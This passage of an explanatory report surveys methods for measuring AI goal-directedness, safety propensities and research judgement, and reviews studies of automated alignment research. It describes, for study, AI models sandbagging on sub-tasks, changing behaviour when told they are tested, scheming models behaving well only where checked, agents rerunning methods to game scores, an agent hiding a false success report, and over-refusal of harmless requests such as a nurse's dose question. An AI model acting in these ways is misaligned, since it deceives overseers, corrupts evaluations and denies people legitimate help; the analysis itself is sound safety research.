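*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) uses the same 18 scales to replace the single idea of "human-level" with a position on each scale, relative to human populations. A system could then rank far above most people in formal science but below them in spatial reasoning. But none of the scales measures planning or honesty, so two models with identical profiles could differ in whether they would tell the hospital about a failed copy.

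### Measuring the parts of a task

A model that can do every part of a task may still do the whole task badly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, use this to separate capability from propensity. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure how well a model does each part, predict how well it would do the whole task if it used those abilities fully, and compare this with what it does:

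goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (predicted score − random score)

A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, even if they are modest, and 0 means it did no better than acting at random.

In one task, the model must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement has a random error of about 10%. Averaging 16 readings of an 8 cm block reduces the typical error from 0.8 cm to 0.2 cm, so a careful model measures each block repeatedly.

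The researchers ask the model to estimate the height of a single block and record its errors. They then simulate thousands of towers by adding errors of that size to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that seem tallest. Suppose random towers average 15 cm and simulated towers average 17 cm. If the model's own towers average 16 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.5.

Another task is to divide five blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. The researchers test separately how many arrangements the model can generate, how accurately it works out their heights, and how well it picks the best one. This separates generating plans from evaluating them, which is useful for comparing Planner and Critic. But five blocks allow only 15 arrangements, so the results are weak evidence of how well a model would generate plans for a hospital.

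The tests covered eight models in spring 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed, but even they seemed to fall slightly short when they had to gather information. The models often took too few measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task. Prompts meant to motivate them helped only a little. Each model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and was distinct from its performance.

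The method assumes that the parts include every ability the whole task needs. Keeping track of several parts at once may itself be an ability, in which case a shortfall could come from difficulty rather than unwillingness. Everitt and colleagues report that goal-directedness differs from the decline in performance on longer text, which rules out one form of this problem.

A model that sandbags on the separate parts causes the opposite error. If it estimates the heights of single blocks carelessly, the predicted tower height might fall from 17 cm to 16 cm. Its actual towers of 16 cm would then earn a perfect score for goal-directedness, which would hide its failure to use its full abilities in the whole task.

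In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also examine a model's internal representations. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, navigate small mazes and compared its moves with the best possible ones. It made more mistakes in larger mazes and those with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. This suggests that the mistakes came from the difficulty of the mazes rather than from how a particular maze looked.

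When the model needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. These detours suggest that its success with the door came partly from a tendency to move towards keys, though that success could easily look like planning.

Arghal and colleagues then trained small programs, called probes, to read the model's position, the goal's location and the next few moves from the model's internal activity. An agent that moves towards the wrong square may have stopped pursuing the goal, or its internal map may place the goal in that square. Comparing its moves with its map can help distinguish these two explanations. In this study, the model's moves broadly fitted its map. But a probe can find information that the model doesn't use, and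 the study covers one fairly small model in a very simple world.

### Modelling single questions

Two models can get the same score for different reasons. Item response theory uses the pattern of answers as well as the total. It gives the chance of success on a question as σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is the logistic function, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones.

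Researchers start with a table showing which models passed which questions. They then find the values for each model's ability (θ) and each question's difficulty (b) and sharpness (a) that make those results most probable, usually with limits to prevent extreme estimates. A question is difficult if few models pass it, and sharp if it clearly separates stronger models from weaker ones.

Suppose a model with an ability of 0 attempts an easy question (difficulty b = −2) and a hard one (b = 2), both with discrimination a = 1.5. It has a 95% chance of passing the easy question and a 5% chance of passing the hard one. Passing only the easy question is about 400 times as likely as passing only the hard one, although the score is one out of two either way. A model that often fails easy questions and passes hard ones is therefore worth examining more closely.

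Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied this method to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. "Success" means giving the response that the benchmark rewards, which is often a refusal, so θ can be a propensity even though it is usually called "ability". They estimated θ for each model on each benchmark, then used factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results to find which estimates were correlated.

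One factor explained only 47% of the variance in these estimates, two explained 69% and three 77%. The researchers named the three factors "refusal strictness", "truthfulness" and "contextual harm". So safety tests seem much harder to reduce to a single number than the ordinary tests used to find the general factor.

Refusal strictness is the clearest of the three. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated at about −0.7 with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Five of the eight benchmarks reward refusal and one penalizes it, so a model that refused everything, including a nurse's question about which dose of a drug is dangerous, would average about 83% on those six.

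The other factors are less convincing. Do-Not-Answer helps define the "truthfulness" factor, although it tests whether models refuse harmful requests. "Contextual harm" rests mainly on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by string matching, so the factor may partly reflect this shared scoring method. Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether there are two dimensions or three.

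They also tested whether unusual patterns of answers reveal a model that changes its behaviour during a test. They told models that they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible, either on every question or only on some. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of normal models, this method detected at least 90% of the selective changes but only 35% of the uniform ones, because a model that is more cautious throughout looks like a stricter model. Comparing a model with its own earlier results detected 84% of the uniform changes. These models were following a prompt, so detection may be less reliable for a model trained to avoid it.

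Item response theory can't show why a model gave an answer. A model that doesn't know how to make a poison and one that knows but refuses to explain may both pass the same question. The estimated difficulties also depend on which models took the test, a dependence that Zhou and colleagues wanted to avoid.

### What each method can separate

| Method | Capacities it can help separate | Differences it can miss |
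|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation | Willingness to help with harm, and general knowledge | Two abilities that rise together in every model tested |
| Rating the demands | Knowledge, reasoning and modelling other minds | Inability and unwillingness, since both produce wrong answers |
| Measuring the parts | Having an ability and using it, or generating plans and evaluating them | Unwillingness and difficulty in combining skills |
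| Item response theory | Strict refusal and truthfulness | Refusing to help and being unable to |

All four methods need good elicitation. Rivera and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens, which could cut off a model that reasons at length. Wang and colleagues ran each model once per benchmark. Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because those models kept making up the results of their own actions. If a poor prompt affects one test more than another, a difference in elicitation can look like a difference between capacities.

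The statistical methods also rely on few models, many of them related. The 18 models in the audit's main comparison came from only eight developers, and six came from OpenAI. If results for models from the same developer correlate at 0.5, those 18 models give about as much information about an average as eight unrelated ones. The larger sample of 192 also includes many related models, with 36 from the Qwen family.

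Paired tests such as MASK and Self-Correction Bench compare a model with itself, so a difference in general ability can't explain why its two responses differ.

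## Judgement on questions that are hard to check

The methods in the previous section all need a way to score answers, and many important decisions don't have one. The hospital can count how many records reached the new servers, but it can't determine by counting whether moving them this year was wise, or whether to trust an agent with the whole network next year. Strategy, threat assessment and the choice of what to research all depend on judgements like these. Experts often disagree about such questions, and the results may come too late to settle them.

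Forecasts are easier to check because events eventually prove them right or wrong, but this can be slow. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of a serious attack on the hospital's network at 10% a year and another at 30%. A year without an attack is only 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, times as likely if the first adviser is right as if the second is. It would take ten such years in a row for the evidence to favour the first adviser by more than ten to one.

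### Evaluating an output and evaluating a process

In an essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it.

| Kind of research | Example | How people evaluate it |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a number | Making a model flatter users less often | They check the number |
| Normal science | Finding out why a model flatters users | They run experiments and test predictions |
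| Conceptual research | Deciding which risks from future models matter most | They think and argue about it |

Leike's claim that evaluation is easier than generation is most doubtful for conceptual research. People have made progress in conceptual fields such as philosophy, but Carlsmith considers their record of evaluating such work fairly weak, because they disagree more widely and for longer than scientists do. A conceptual question can also become an empirical one. Researchers could once only argue about whether a model might deceive its trainers, but they can now study the question with experiments.

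Carlsmith also distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it, though most people do some of both. A physicist can check whether a string theory textbook is accurate by reading it, which evaluates the output. Someone who can't follow the physics can still ask who wrote the book and how carefully they work, which evaluates the process.

Conceptual research is hard to evaluate by either its output or its process. No experiment or proof settles whether the output is right, and when the best experts disagree, it isn't clear whose opinion should be the standard. The process is easier to evaluate with a human colleague, since there is often good reason to believe they are trying to get the right answer. With an AI system, people have to work out whether its good behaviour on questions they can check will carry over to questions they can't. Researchers can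 study this with experiments, but they need some conceptual questions with known answers, which are scarce. A scheming model could also behave well only on questions people can check.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that training on human feedback can leave a model with the errors that people are unlikely to catch. Suppose a person's report contains ten errors and a reviewer catches eight, leaving two. A model trained on the same reviewer's feedback might make only four errors, but all of a kind the reviewer can't recognise. All four would remain after review, twice as many as in the person's report.

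Carlsmith is still cautiously optimistic. He thinks people can evaluate experimental alignment research about as well as they evaluate biology or physics, and that AI systems could do a great deal of this research. He thinks some of it could improve the methods for evaluating conceptual research.

### What people would need before relying on AI

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), Greenblatt and Stastny describe the abilities an AI system would need before people could leave safety research and the related decisions to it. They mostly set scheming aside and ask what else could go wrong.

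Besides automating AI research, the system would have to do messy conceptual work, anticipate safety problems, and make good strategic decisions with little feedback. It would also need to form and revise its beliefs well. To decide whether to build a more capable successor, for example, it would need to foresee how the successor might fail before there were any failures to study, judge whether more testing was worth the delay, and notice if its own confidence came from wishful thinking.

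Greenblatt and Stastny suggest that matching top human experts is a reasonable target, though they say nobody really knows how much is enough. The system wouldn't have to be better than people at everything, because its strengths could make up for some weaknesses.

Greenblatt and Stastny respond to the objection that good epistemics must be very hard to achieve because safety researchers disagree so much. They think the epistemics of any of several prominent researchers would probably be good enough, despite these disagreements. They expect mistakes of this kind to make the work perhaps five times slower, but not to ruin it. They also suggest having AI systems combine several ways of reasoning.

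Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, pointed out that experts rarely combine views in this way themselves. Each acts on their own opinion, with some helping AI companies and others trying to hinder them. Dai asked whether a combination of their views would share their biases. Greenblatt replied that he had already allowed for such biases, but accepted that companies might prefer their own way of reasoning to a mixture of views.

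Greenblatt and Stastny suggest training these abilities on tasks that require similar skills but are easy to score, such as forecasting, or games in which the player is unsure how the game works. Researchers could test the abilities by asking a model to reproduce findings from unpublished research. Both ideas assume that skill on these tasks carries over to questions without a known answer. Carlsmith raises the same problem about evaluating a process.

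### The case for improving judgement first

Greenblatt and Stastny would rather rely on models only slightly more capable than the work requires, because they expect stronger models to be more likely to scheme and harder to control. If developers can train a weaker model to have good enough judgement, they don't have to wait for a stronger one. Companies may neglect this training, since commercial pressure mostly rewards skills that show results quickly.

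A simple model shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a system with general ability G has judgement G + T, where T is the gain from training aimed at judgement. Its ability to scheme is G + kT, where k is the share of that gain that carries over to scheming. If people need judgement of at least J, developers can stop when G reaches J − T, and at that point

ability to scheme = J − (1 − k)T

With J = 100, T = 20 and k = 0.25, the ability to scheme is 85, compared with 100 without the extra training. The training therefore helps whenever k is below 1. A value below 1 seems plausible, because a schemer also needs abilities that training in judgement may hardly improve, such as reasoning without writing the steps down.

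But the benefit depends on developers stopping early. If they continue until G is 100, the ability to scheme rises to 105, and the extra training has made things worse.

### Objections

Better judgement could also make a model more inclined to scheme. A model may have slightly wrong aims without noticing that they conflict with what people want. For example, the hospital's agent might aim for a status page that reports success, without having considered that the manager would object. If it became better at reflecting on its aims, it might realise this and start hiding what it was doing. People who find this likely would prefer models with as little conceptual ability as possible for a given level of usefulness. The simple model above leaves this out because it covers only what a system can do.

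People could also misuse an AI system's good judgement. A system that is good at strategy and forecasting would be useful to a company executive or official who wanted to seize power illegally. Supervision may not prevent this, because the same person might be able to switch the supervision off.

Another objection is that good judgement about research would speed up AI development in general. Greenblatt and Stastny therefore prefer to improve narrower skills, such as philosophical reasoning, rather than make models more useful overall. Supporters of better judgement add that a wise adviser might recommend slowing down. This would help only if the company listened, and Greenblatt and Stastny warn that companies would have an incentive to train models not to call them reckless.

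It may also be impossible to train judgement separately from general ability. Wei Dai raised this concern in a discussion of AI advisers, arguing that AI systems learn much less from each example than people do and make up for it with enormous amounts of data. They can therefore become superhuman at games, mathematics and coding while lagging in philosophy and long-term strategy, where data is scarce. If good judgement requires learning more from each example, giving AI systems that ability could make them more capable at almost everything.

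The person he was writing to agreed that this was a difficulty and suggested two ways to address it. Developers could invest heavily in examples of good reasoning about unclear questions, though he had no ready example of this approach. They could also combine existing models in a structured system, for instance by having them debate.

Greenblatt and Stastny have a related worry that if AI systems need to learn from a few examples as well as top experts do, they could soon become far better than people by applying that ability to much more data. They guess that such learning isn't necessary, but they aren't confident. The study by Hardy and colleagues slightly supports the idea of separate training, since tuning seemed to improve how well models followed instructions far more than size did. But instruction-following is easy to check, so judgement may be harder to improve in the same way.

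### Automated research with a score

Two studies from the summer of 2026 gave AI agents research to do, but only one gave them a score to improve. The first, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, came from an Anthropic fellowship programme. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, in small open models. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried them and shared the results.

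Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share achieved = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root. A method that achieved 0.4 on each of three benchmarks would score 0.4 overall, while one that achieved 0.8, 0.8 and 0 would score 0. This prevented agents from ignoring a benchmark. The top-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved the model's result on a benchmark that the agents never saw.

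For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents also produced about 150 scored methods per failure, compared with about four human ideas. If both sets of ideas came from the same normal distribution, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average and the best of four only about 1.0. The agents could therefore have won without having better ideas on average.

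The score also left some things for people to judge. The best methods made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points out of 100 in five of them. These drops were too small for the methods to fail the study's check on general capability, so somebody would still have to decide whether a more honest model was worth the loss. The researchers also classified 39 of the agents' 1,601 proposed methods as cheating, mostly because an agent had rerun the same method hoping to get a better score by chance.

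### Automated research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain type of model has changed in character. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

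The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faults in rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. But the authors rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The researchers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones. The agents then tested these ideas on small or artificial data sets and gave them up too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting changes in the data and, when they failed, concluded that no such method would work. Both spent less than half of their budget for model use.

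Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures, although this agent spent its whole budget in just over two days. Two questions is still a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the study's design and interpretation.

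### Did generation outrun judgement?

Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference in general ability can't explain why one set of agents succeeded and the other failed. The tasks differed in several ways.

| | Ten alignment failures | Two research questions |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents had to decide | How to raise a score | What would count as a good answer, and how to find it |
| Feedback | A score for each method | Written reviews by AI systems |
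| Attempts | About 150 scored methods per failure | One final paper per question |
| Standard for success | Beating the original model and a few human ideas | A paper good enough for a leading conference |

The contrast fits the idea that AI systems can now produce research faster than they can judge what is worth producing. In the first study, people chose the failures and the benchmarks, and which methods were kept depended on the score. The agents' success is therefore weak evidence that they could have recognised good research without a score. But the second task also required more originality and allowed fewer attempts, so poor judgement may not be the only reason the agents failed.

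A separate AI reviewer read only the agents' finished drafts. It never accepted one, and it found many of the faults that the authors later found. Kirgis and colleagues take this as a sign that AI systems may judge research better than they produce it. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The reviewer was also too generous, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that the authors rejected outright.

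The agents did little with these criticisms. They qualified their claims instead of running the better experiments they needed, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewing tools. This looks like poor judgement about which criticisms mattered, but the agents may also have lacked ideas for fixing the faults. The researchers disagree about the cause.

Researchers could test the reviewer by giving it a mix of strong and weak unpublished papers and reporting how often it accepted each kind. To test the agents' judgement, they could have an expert choose the research direction and leave the rest to the agents. Chen and colleagues did something similar by starting 30 runs from the human ideas, and these did about as well as runs in which the agents chose their own direction. But those agents could use a score to decide when to abandon an idea. If an expert's direction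 greatly improved the agents' papers on an open question, that would be good evidence that the agents had lacked judgement rather than the ability to do the work.
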